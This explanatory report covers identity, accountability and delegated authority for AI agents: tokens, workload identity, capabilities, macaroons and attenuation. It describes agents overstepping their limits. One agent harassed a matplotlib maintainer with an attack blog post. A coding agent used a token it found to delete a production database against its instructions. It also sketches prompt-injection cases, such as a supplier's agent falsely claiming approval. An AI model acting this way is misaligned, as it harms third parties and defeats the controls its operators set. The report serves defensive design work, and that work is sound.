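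Sharing credentials, such as a password or key, can make it unclear who took an action. If all of a hospital's agents log in to the ordering system with one account, the log shows that an agent placed an order, but not which agent. If an agent uses a person's own login, the log may attribute the order to that person, even though they did nothing.

Services often log an agent's actions the same way they log the user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The glove order would then appear under Asha's name, as though she had picked the supplier herself. The hardest case is an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing, because South considers its actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

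These practices seem to be common. Citing the Cloud Security Alliance note, Stojan reports that 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agents from people in their logs. The note combines largely vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and by its own description it was AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The figures are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact size.

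Part of the problem is easy to fix. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, looks at engineers who run coding agents on their own laptops, where the company's cloud provider sees only the engineer's account. Claude Code, Codex and other agents already attach a session identifier to the tools they launch. Steele proposes that the company's login service add three facts to the agent's token, a digital credential that a service checks before it allows an action. The token would record whether a person or an agent is acting, which agent it is, and which session it belongs to. The cloud provider's activity log would then show all three.

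Agents generally do not hide what they are, and Steele relies on this. But an agent with command-line access might remove or change the identifier, particularly after a prompt injection, so the login service also needs a way to verify the information the laptop sends.

An organisation can also lose track of who gave an instruction when one agent serves several people. Suppose Asha and a theatre nurse both write to the purchasing agent in a shared chat channel. Asha asks for gloves, the nurse adds a remark about the size, and the agent treats the two messages as one instruction. If the harness records only that the request came from the channel, nobody can tell later who asked for what. The nurse may also have no right to see the supplier prices that the agent posts in reply.

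The main standards for granting software access were designed for individual users, and South found no popular protocol for agents shared by a group. A hospital could avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent start a separate task for each request and record who made it. This is awkward for teams that work on one task together, as programmers often do, so the problem remains for them.

In other cases the identity system works as designed but does not show who is responsible for an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, drew on dynamic client registration to make connections easy. This method lets any program register with a service and receive credentials. South warns that on an open service this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone else accountable. The service can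 recognise a returning client but has no one to contact if that client misbehaves.

Other standards leave similar gaps. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that MCP leaves identity out of its scope by design. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, asked companies how they might identify agents and what information was essential. In a later post that drew on the replies, NIST wrote that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades.

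### When the owner leaves

When an employee leaves, the personnel department closes their record, and in many companies this automatically closes their accounts on other systems. The systems can share this change through a standard called SCIM. This arrangement works poorly for agents. If the purchasing agent ran on Daniel's account, his departure could stop it in the middle of an order. If it had its own account, it could go on buying supplies for months after he left, with no one answering for it.

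South recommends managing agents separately from any single user's account, with a set procedure for transferring ownership. A proposed extension of SCIM would give each agent its own record, listing its owners and group memberships. On the day Daniel resigned, the hospital's personnel system could then flag every agent he owned. His deputy would take over each one or shut it down, and any agent that nobody accepted would stop by default.

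Cancelling a retired agent's current credentials may leave its registration in place, along with the permissions that other systems gave it, and an attacker could revive them. South therefore calls for removing the identity itself from every connected system and transferring or deleting any data the agent held. This is harder for agents than for employees because agents are created and retired so quickly. A quarterly review of accounts might catch a forgotten employee login but would miss a subagent that ran for one minute.

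### What outsiders can find out

The supplier cannot look Daniel up in the hospital's records, so it relies on what the negotiator discloses. Few agents disclose anything verifiable. Stojan reports that Arkose Labs, a security vendor, classified 77.4% of the agent sessions it observed as legitimate and found that 97.7% of those carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented.

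The vendor has a commercial interest in the problem, and the result depends on the vendor's own method of deciding which sessions are legitimate. A missing disclosure doesn't mean the operator was trying to hide, since many websites have no way to receive one. Even so, a supplier that rejected every unidentified agent would probably turn away many real customers.

In February 2026, an AI agent harmed a volunteer software maintainer who could not find out who was operating it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. The agent then looked up information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. Shambaugh described the episode on his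 own blog and asked the operator to come forward.

Someone later wrote to Shambaugh as the agent's operator but stayed anonymous. By Shambaugh's account, this person called the agent a social experiment and denied telling it to write the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

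The agent had a name, an account on a code-sharing site and a blog, so anyone could recognise it from one day to the next. None of these led to a person. Shambaugh could reply to the post publicly, but he had nobody to question or seek redress from.

### Model, product, instance and principal

The question "Which agent was it?" can have several correct answers, because thousands of separate instances may run on one model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares these instances to aircraft. Every Boeing 747 shares a design, but the number on the tail identifies one aircraft with its own history of repairs and incidents.

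Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, were still discussing this distinction. Existing standards have not always been clear about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The supplier in the glove purchase could ask for any of these:

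| Identity | In the glove purchase | Use to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the negotiator | Little, unless that model has a known weakness |
| Product | The purchasing software that the hospital rents | Knowing which vendor to tell about a fault |
| Instance | This negotiator, in this negotiation | A reference number for later questions or complaints |
| Principal | The hospital | Knowing who will receive the gloves and pay for them |

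To accept an order, the supplier mainly needs to know that it is dealing with the hospital and that the negotiator has authority to agree to the price. It does not need Asha's name. If there is a dispute, knowing which instance of the negotiator was involved lets the hospital find the right messages. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that an agent can prove its authority without identifying the person who granted it.

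The supplier can reasonably ask for less at an earlier stage. Anyone can ask for a price list, so a negotiator that is only requesting a quote may not need to identify itself. Chan and colleagues would concentrate requirements on actions that directly affect the world, such as large payments and contact with people. The agent that attacked Shambaugh would fall under contact with people.

The hospital needs the same information about the supplier. Lin and colleagues describe a laptop purchase in which the buyer's agent finds the seller's agent in a trusted directory and each verifies the other before they discuss stock or payment. In Asha's case, the hospital would have learned from this check who was selling the gloves. The check would have prevented the purchase only if something had then compared the seller's identity with the list of approved suppliers.

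### Four designs for an agent's identity

The main proposals all rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. The proposals differ in who signs and what the signature covers.

| Design | Who issues it | Who checks it | What a valid one proves |
|---|---|---|---|
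| Instance ID | The company that runs the agent | Services, users and other agents, and later investigators | The company assigned this ID to this instance |
| Token naming user and agent | The organisation's login service | The service that the agent wants to use | This user delegated a task to this agent |
| Workload identity | The organisation that controls the computers | Any system that trusts that organisation's credentials | This software passed the organisation's checks and holds the right key |
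| Decentralised identifier with signed credentials | The operator creates the identifier, and a trusted body signs the credentials | Anyone who trusts that body | The agent controls the identifier, and the body vouches for the claims about it |

#### Instance IDs

Chan and colleagues propose an ID that contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier consists of a code for the system and a code for the instance. The attributes are facts about the instance or links to those facts. The first attributes they suggest including are a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

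The links between parent and child are the most useful part of an ID for agents that create subagents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several others, perhaps through different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records the ID behind each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might identify the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

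An ID is also easy to misuse unless the recipient can verify it. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration in transit, and a signature from the company lets the recipient detect a forgery. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to bind it to the specific messages the instance sends. Even then, the recipient has to trust the company, which may have made a mistake in the ID's attributes.

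Rules for IDs also need to cover restarts and copies. Chan and colleagues suggest that an instance should keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its history still helps explain its behaviour. If a conversation splits into two branches, each should receive a new ID with a link to the original. Under these rules, a negotiator that the hospital resumed to ask about the gloves would keep its ID, while a fork of the purchasing agent would get a new one.

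The scheme is weakest when there is no company to issue the ID. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on its operator's own set-up, and each model provider saw only part of its activity. Users can also break the chain by copying text from one instance to another by hand. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

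#### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

South wants organisations to stop letting agents impersonate their users. When Asha delegates a task, the hospital's login service would issue a token with her identifier in one field and the agent's in another. The ordering system could then log that the purchasing agent acted for Asha, instead of misleadingly recording only her name. The agent's permissions are a separate matter from the identities in the token.

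This works well inside one organisation, where every system trusts the same login service. It is less suited to the glove negotiation, because the supplier has no reason to trust the hospital's service unless the two have arranged it. Microsoft, Okta and other vendors now sell identity systems for agents, but South found that these only partly work together. If that continues, an agent could need a different identity for each vendor's system.

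The token also identifies the user rather than the owner. If Asha instructs the agent, the token contains her name, and the hospital has to look up the owner, Daniel, in its own records. An agent that runs on a schedule may have no user, in which case the record of its owner is the only link to a person.

#### Workload identity and AIMS

A workload is a running piece of software, and large companies have long given workloads identities so that their systems can recognise one another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to agents under the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It describes how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that the field had the standards it needed but lacked a plan for putting them together.

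In the glove purchase, when the harness starts the negotiator, a separate component would check where the negotiator is running, what software it consists of and how it is configured. If the results meet the hospital's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential that ties a secret key to the negotiator's identifier. The system renews the credential for as long as the negotiator runs. When the negotiator contacts another system, it proves that it holds the key.

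Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. They reject fixed API keys, the long strings of characters that many programs use as passwords, because anyone who obtains a key can use it, and the key does not show who is using it. They also require the harness to hold the agent's credentials and keep them from the language model, so that the model cannot reveal them in response to a supplier's message.

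Of the four designs, AIMS has probably made the most progress towards a common standard. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which could still change considerably. Lombardo, who works for Amazon's cloud business, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' software connect to their platforms with short-lived credentials of this kind.

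The supplier would still have difficulty checking the negotiator. South notes that workload identity depends on controlling the computers where the software runs, and the supplier cannot inspect the hospital's. AIMS addresses this by letting an agent exchange its credential for one that another organisation accepts, but the two organisations must already have some basis for trusting each other. NIST's project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that their recommended controls depend on.

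*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, would partly solve this problem. The platform that hosts the agents would confirm each one's identity. A supplier that configured its system once to trust the platform could then recognise new agents, including short-lived ones. The platform would never reassign an identifier, so a complaint about the gloves six months later could not lead to the wrong agent. But the draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf. The negotiator acts for the hospital, so the supplier would need another mechanism to verify that.

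Workload identity does not by itself supply an owner either. Kasselman and colleagues' July draft does not require identifiers or credentials to include an owner's name, although a credential may carry additional attributes. The hospital would be wise to add one that refers to Daniel's entry in its records.

#### Decentralised identifiers

The holder of a decentralised identifier creates it from a public key, without needing a central registry. The identifier points to a document containing the holder's public keys, so the holder can prove control of the identifier by signing a message. That proof alone doesn't establish who the holder is, and one person could create thousands of identifiers in an afternoon.

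The useful information comes from credentials that others sign. The hospital could sign a statement that an identifier belongs to its negotiator, and another that the negotiator may bargain over gloves until Friday. The negotiator would present both to the supplier, which would check the hospital's signature. The supplier would not need an account with the hospital or access to its systems, so this design suits them better than workload identity alone. The supplier would still need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the hospital.

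Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that agents need such identifiers because operators can copy and retire agents in moments, on platforms that share no registrar. Their system would bind each agent to a responsible person for a limited time. It would also record fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, to catch an operator who builds a good reputation and then secretly switches models. The hospital would need a new fingerprint whenever its vendor updated the model, which could be often.

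Lin and colleagues make a related objection to relying on keys. A key proves only that someone possesses it, so a thief who copied the negotiator's key would pass the check. Their system adds a biometric check of the person operating the agent, a public record on a blockchain that links the agent to its user, and a mathematical proof that the running program matches the registered one. In their prototype, checking a proof takes milliseconds.

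The biometric check suits a personal assistant better than a purchasing agent that three buyers share and that has to keep working after Daniel leaves the company. The proof about the program is also limited, because the correct program, running for the correct user, could still have bought the wrong gloves.

Industry interest in the approach continues. In *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the Decentralized Identity Foundation announced new members for its working group on trusted agents. For now, though, a single hospital may need only workload identity for its own systems and a statement it signs for suppliers.

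### Whether traceable agents expose their users

An agent identity that helps investigators can also help others monitor the user. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals much more than a record of visits to airline websites would. If several services could link the agent's activities to one another and to its user, they could piece together the person's plans, health and finances.

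An agent's ID can expose its user even if the ID is made of random characters. Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user. The company that issued the ID may also keep a database linking it to an account, and hackers could steal that database or a government could demand it. Businesses might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some.

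The usual reply is that an agent can prove its authority without revealing the person behind it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information that makes it true. With one, the negotiator could prove that an approved hospital had authorised it to spend up to $5,000 without naming Asha or the hospital. Simpler measures also help. Kasselman and colleagues advise putting as little personal information as possible in tokens and telling another organisation only what it needs to decide on the request.

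This reply is convincing when a service is deciding whether to deal with an agent, but weaker afterwards, because someone who has been harmed needs to reach a person. The hospital can meet both needs by giving the supplier a reference number and keeping the link to Asha and Daniel in its own records. The supplier would then complain to the hospital, which would find out who was responsible.

A reference number that never changes would still let suppliers compare what they know about the hospital's purchases. Using a different number with each supplier would prevent that, but it would also make it harder to notice an agent that misbehaves in many places, and Chan and colleagues expect noticing such agents to be one of the main benefits of IDs. South sees a tension here and considers it a significant challenge to fit the cryptographic methods into existing standards and regulations. Traceability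 does little harm to Asha, who is doing her job with the hospital's money, but it could do great harm to the person with the job interview. A rule that suits hospital purchasing would therefore be a poor one to apply to everyone.

Identifying agents could also harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. South warns of a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and the rest face restrictions. Someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate could have to choose between privacy and access.

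Shambaugh's case suggests a possible compromise. A site that lets agents publish or contact people could require proof that a trusted body has verified the person responsible, without learning that person's name. The body would disclose the name only under set conditions, such as a court order. Shambaugh would then have had a way to reach the operator, and operators whose agents harmed nobody would have stayed anonymous. The arrangement would depend on the body keeping the names safe, and an operator determined to hide could still publish on a site that didn't require proof.

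## Granting authority and narrowing it at each delegation

An identity lets the purchasing agent show the ordering system who it is, but the hospital still has to decide what the agent may do and how much of that permission each subagent should receive. An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take, with their limits on amount, time and target. Programmers saw delegated authority go badly wrong long before language models existed.

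### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case, a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, where the company also kept its billing records.

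One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence and allowed it. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the customer's authority for debugging output and Tymshare's for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use.

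The obvious repairs don't work well. A compiler that blocked writes outside the customer's own directory would reject legitimate requests. If it blocked writes only to the billing file, programmers would have to update the compiler whenever anyone added another sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare later added the licence. Similarly, an agent can work safely for months and then become unsafe when someone connects it to a payment system.

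### Ambient authority and capabilities

Authority is ambient when a program can use it without specifying which permission it is using. The compiler supplied only a file name, and the operating system accepted the request because one of the compiler's permissions happened to allow it.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to do this on an ordinary operating system by having the program that starts the compiler open the output file and pass the compiler the open file instead of its name.

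Hardy had an interest in promoting this principle because he worked for a company that had built an operating system on it. Later theory supports his distinction, though. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

### A deleted production database

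Ambient authority contributed to a well-documented accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder described the accident in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). On 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

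The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted contained the production database and its most accessible backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

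Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and it extended this delay to deletions requested by programs.

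Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment, and that the token in question had the broadest scope available. He conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he lists limit where a token works but not whether it can delete things. A token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete its database. Railway offered finer permissions through a separate route meant for outside applications.

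Nobody tricked this agent, so it was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. But its token gave the holder power over any volume the holder could name, whatever the reason for the request. When Crane asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. The agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The accident supports Crane's conclusion that such instructions are only advisory and that the token system and the hosting service have to enforce the limits.

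### The same failure between two agents

The invented glove purchase could go wrong the same way the compiler did. Suppose the ordering subagent can place orders but the negotiator cannot. The supplier's agent tells the negotiator that the hospital's finance team has already approved the deal and that the price expires in an hour. The negotiator passes this on as "approved offer, order now". The ordering subagent places the order with the hospital's credentials, and the ordering system accepts it because they are valid.

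The supplier's agent corresponds to the Tymshare customer, and the ordering subagent to the compiler. The supplier's agent had no access to the hospital's ordering system and didn't need it, because it could influence the ordering subagent, which had access.

Tymshare's command for choosing between authorities would help even less here. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own statistics, but a language model receives the hospital's instructions and the supplier's claims in one context, so a prompt injection could lead it to choose the wrong authority.

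A capability would remove that choice. The purchasing agent, or better still a conventional program, would check the supplier against the approved list and then give the ordering subagent a capability for one order from that supplier. The subagent could not order from anyone else, no matter how persuasive the message. However, if the subagent held capabilities for two approved suppliers, a message from one could still lead it to use the wrong capability.

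### The attenuation rule

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time an agent passes it on, so that no recipient holds more than the giver. Let A(x) be the set of actions that agent x may take. Each action includes its details, so "order gloves for $4,800 from this supplier on Thursday" is a single member of the set, and a limit of $5,000 per order removes every larger order. The rule is then:

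A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

If every delegation follows this rule, no agent in the tree can have more authority than the first one. The proof is by induction. Take any chain of agents a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, in which each agent created the next. We need to show that A(aₙ) ⊆ A(a₀) for every n.

- **Base case:** For n = 0, the claim is A(a₀) ⊆ A(a₀), which is true because every set is a subset of itself.
- **Inductive step:** Suppose that A(aₖ) ⊆ A(a₀) for some k. The rule gives A(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(aₖ). Every action open to aₖ₊₁ is therefore open to aₖ, and so to a₀. Hence A(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(a₀).

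Every descendant is at the end of some such chain, so the result covers the whole tree. This means the hospital can check each handover separately and doesn't have to predict how many subagents its agent will create. The capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed applies the same idea to tools.

The proof depends on two conditions that real systems often violate. An agent must get all its authority from its parent, but the agent at PocketOS got some from a file it found. The rule must also hold for as long as the child exists. If Asha lowers the limit to $3,000 after the ordering subagent has started, and the subagent still has a $5,000 token, it has more authority than its parent.

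### What the rule does not prevent

Even a system that follows the rule perfectly can have a confused deputy, because the rule limits only what each agent may do itself, not what it can get other agents to do. The negotiator has no permission to place orders, but if the ordering subagent does whatever the negotiator asks, the negotiator can still cause orders to be placed.

The hospital could treat the negotiator's message as information and require approval for each order from something that has authority over orders, such as the purchasing agent. This works better than requiring every request to fall within the authority of both the agent that asks and the agent that acts, A(negotiator) ∩ A(ordering). The negotiator has no authority to place orders, so that intersection contains none, and the hospital would never buy any gloves.

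Spending limits can also add up across subagents. If the purchasing agent creates three subagents that can place orders, each with Asha's $5,000 cap, together they can spend $15,000. If each of them creates three more with the same cap, the twelve subagents can spend $60,000. None of them exceeds its own limit or its parent's. The rule only restricts each agent's permissions relative to its parent's, but Asha meant to limit the total.

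The simplest way to enforce a total is to split it. The purchasing agent could give the three subagents $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000 and keep nothing for itself. However the subagents behave, they cannot spend more than $5,000 between them, and they don't need to communicate. The drawback is that one subagent can run short while the others have money left. No subagent could place a $4,800 order, even if nobody had spent anything, unless the subagents returned their shares and the purchasing agent divided the budget again.

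With a shared ledger, all the subagents draw on one balance. Before placing an order, a subagent reserves the amount in the ledger, and the reservation fails if too little remains. Any one subagent can spend $4,800, provided the others have spent no more than $200. The ledger has to check the balance and make the reservation as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two subagents could both read a balance of $5,000 and both spend it.

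A ledger makes every purchase depend on one service, which may be slow or unavailable. It also needs rules for releasing money when an order fails. Splitting is therefore better when subagents work offline or make many small purchases of predictable size, and a ledger is better for a few large purchases. For Asha's gloves, the hospital could avoid most of the problem by letting only one subagent place orders and having the ordering system keep a running total for the task.

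### Recording a chain of delegation with token exchange

To enforce any of these limits, the ordering system needs evidence of an agent's authority. One established way to provide it builds on OAuth, the family of standards that lets people connect, say, a calendar to another application without sharing their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020, RFC 8693) describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits its next step.

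In the glove purchase, the purchasing agent starts with a token that names Asha as the user and itself as the agent acting for her. The ordering subagent sends the hospital's login service this token and another that proves its own identity. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it needs. The login service validates the tokens and applies the hospital's policy. It may look for a field called "may_act" in Asha's token, which identifies who is allowed to act for her. If it approves, it issues a new token with contents like these:

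```
{
  "sub": "asha",
  "aud": "ordering-system",
  "scope": "place-order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the person the agents act for, and "aud" is the system that should accept the token. The outer "act" (for "actor") names the agent now using the token, and the "act" inside it names the agent that acted before. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost. The token should also expire soon; the one in the standard's worked example lasts one minute.

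Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its decision on the outermost fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". The hospital might want to block any order that has passed through an agent in contact with outsiders. If the negotiator appeared in an inner layer, the ordering system could log this but could not refuse the order because of it. The hospital would have to apply its rule elsewhere, most naturally when the login service decides whether to issue the token.

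Token exchange doesn't guarantee narrower authority either. Jones and colleagues say that a new token may be narrower than the old one, but they leave this to each organisation's policy. They also let each service define what its permissions mean, so a $5,000 limit works only if the ordering system has defined one. A request can be broader than it looks, because a token's permissions apply at every system listed in it. If a subagent requests permission to read and to order at both the catalogue and the payment system, it is requesting all four combinations.

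Exchanging a token leaves the original valid and doesn't closely link it to the new one. If the login service later changes the original, the new token doesn't automatically change with it. The standard therefore doesn't ensure that a child's authority stays within its parent's over time, as the induction proof requires.

Several proposals would make the chain more reliable. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that the standard has no common rules for extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. They define six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would give the "act" field the same structure in different kinds of token. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, would add signed evidence from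 each earlier step. Without it, a service has to trust the issuer of the latest token to have copied the earlier part of the chain faithfully, a weakness that matters most between organisations.

### Narrowing a token with macaroons

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction is called a caveat, and a service accepts a request only if the request satisfies every caveat in the macaroon. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design as an improvement on the cookies that websites use to recognise logged-in users.

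The design relies on a keyed hash called HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key. Suppose the ordering system has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with a random identifier N. The purchasing agent adds a caveat c₁, "at most $5,000 per order", and the ordering subagent later adds c₂, "this supplier only". The signatures are:

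- s₀ = HMAC(K, N)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Each signature is the key used to compute the next one. The purchasing agent receives N and s₀. It computes s₁ and gives the ordering subagent N, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. If the ordering subagent passes the macaroon to a helper, it computes s₂ and gives the helper N, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. When the helper places an order, the ordering system starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks the order against both caveats.

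The helper cannot remove the restriction to one supplier, because a macaroon with only c₁ needs the signature s₁, which the helper never received and cannot calculate from s₂. If it changes $5,000 to $50,000, the recomputed chain no longer matches. It can add a caveat of "at most $50,000", but the order must still satisfy the $5,000 caveat. Adding a caveat c therefore always produces A(child) = A(parent) ∩ {actions that satisfy c}, which is a subset of A(parent), so the attenuation rule holds without an administrator having to remember it.

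In one example from the paper, an online forum holds a macaroon for blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service. The forum derives a macaroon for one user that covers only block 235, works from a single network address and expires about a week before the forum's own. Otherwise, the forum would have to relay all the user's requests, which adds delay, or ask the storage service for a new credential each time.

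A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation. For example, the purchasing agent could add a caveat that requires the budget ledger to confirm a reservation. Without a check like this, macaroons, like any other token, don't limit total spending. Three copies with a limit of $5,000 per order would still allow $15,000 in orders.

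Macaroons have disadvantages too. Anyone who steals one can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or user. In the basic design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key. So the supplier could not check a macaroon that the hospital's negotiator presented as proof of its authority. The paper outlines a version with public keys that would solve this. In a 2024 presentation, Neil Madden explained how to use macaroons with OAuth but gave reasons to avoid them, including that they have no standard and that few people like a commonly used software library for them.

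| | Token exchange | Macaroons, basic design |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the authority | The login service | Any holder |
| Contact needed at each handover | With the login service | None |
| Whether a holder can widen it | Only if the login service agrees | No |
| Record of earlier agents | Nested "act" fields | None, unless holders add one |
| Who can verify it | Services that trust the login service | Only the service that issued it |

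Token exchange is probably the easier choice for a hospital with three subagents, because the hospital's login service may already support it and the record of actors is useful afterwards. Macaroons become more attractive for an orchestrator with 300 subagents, because the orchestrator would otherwise have to contact the login service 300 times.

### One check at the start or a check at every step

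The hospital could check the purchasing agent's authority once, when Asha gives it the task. A single check takes little effort and cannot interrupt the work later, but the agent chooses its supplier only after it has started. By then the budget may also have shrunk, or Asha may have changed her instructions.

Checking every action before it runs catches these changes, but it adds delay and reduces reliability. Automated checks usually add little delay. The agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over several days. If each check took a twentieth of a second, checking them all would add about 15 minutes. The greater difficulties are writing a policy that covers every action, keeping the checking service available, and dealing with legitimate actions that it blocks by mistake.

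Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, set out a system of checks at every step. The authors, who work at Volkswagen and Scania subsidiaries, argue that a good result is not enough if an agent reached it through an action it had no right to take. Their method combines the rules that apply to a caller and to the agent it calls:

- The called agent runs under the least restrictive security profile that is at least as strict as both agents' profiles.
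- It may use only the tools that both sets of rules allow.
- Its budget and its access to memory can only shrink.
- Any requirement for human approval carries over to it.

If the purchasing agent needs a person's approval for a new supplier, for example, it cannot avoid that requirement by delegating the order to a subagent with looser rules. When applying the budget rule, the system must subtract what other subagents have already spent, or it will repeat the $15,000 problem. The method also limits wasted spending on computation. Once an unattended agent has used much of its budget without producing anything, the system restricts it to actions that save a draft or partial result.

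In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, letting through about one in nineteen, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. If a task involved ten attempted violations and the system had an independent 94.8% chance of catching each, the chance of missing at least one would be about 41%. Tripathi and colleagues measured success against their own rules rather than a public benchmark, so the figures show how well the system enforces its policy but provide little evidence of whether the policy is good.

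Some people want a person to approve each sensitive action. Mohamad Khalil Yossif, whose company Yuthent develops such a method, raised this in May 2026 with Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, a chair of the IETF's OAuth group, on the group's mailing list. Yossif argued that once a service has issued a token, even after a fresh login, the token can authorise many actions the user never sees. He proposed that the user's own device provide proof that a specific person approved a specific amount and recipient. For the gloves, Asha would confirm "$4,800 to this supplier" on her phone. That would probably have prevented the purchase if the screen had also shown that the supplier was unapproved, but she could not confirm every price search this way.

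### Matching authority to the task

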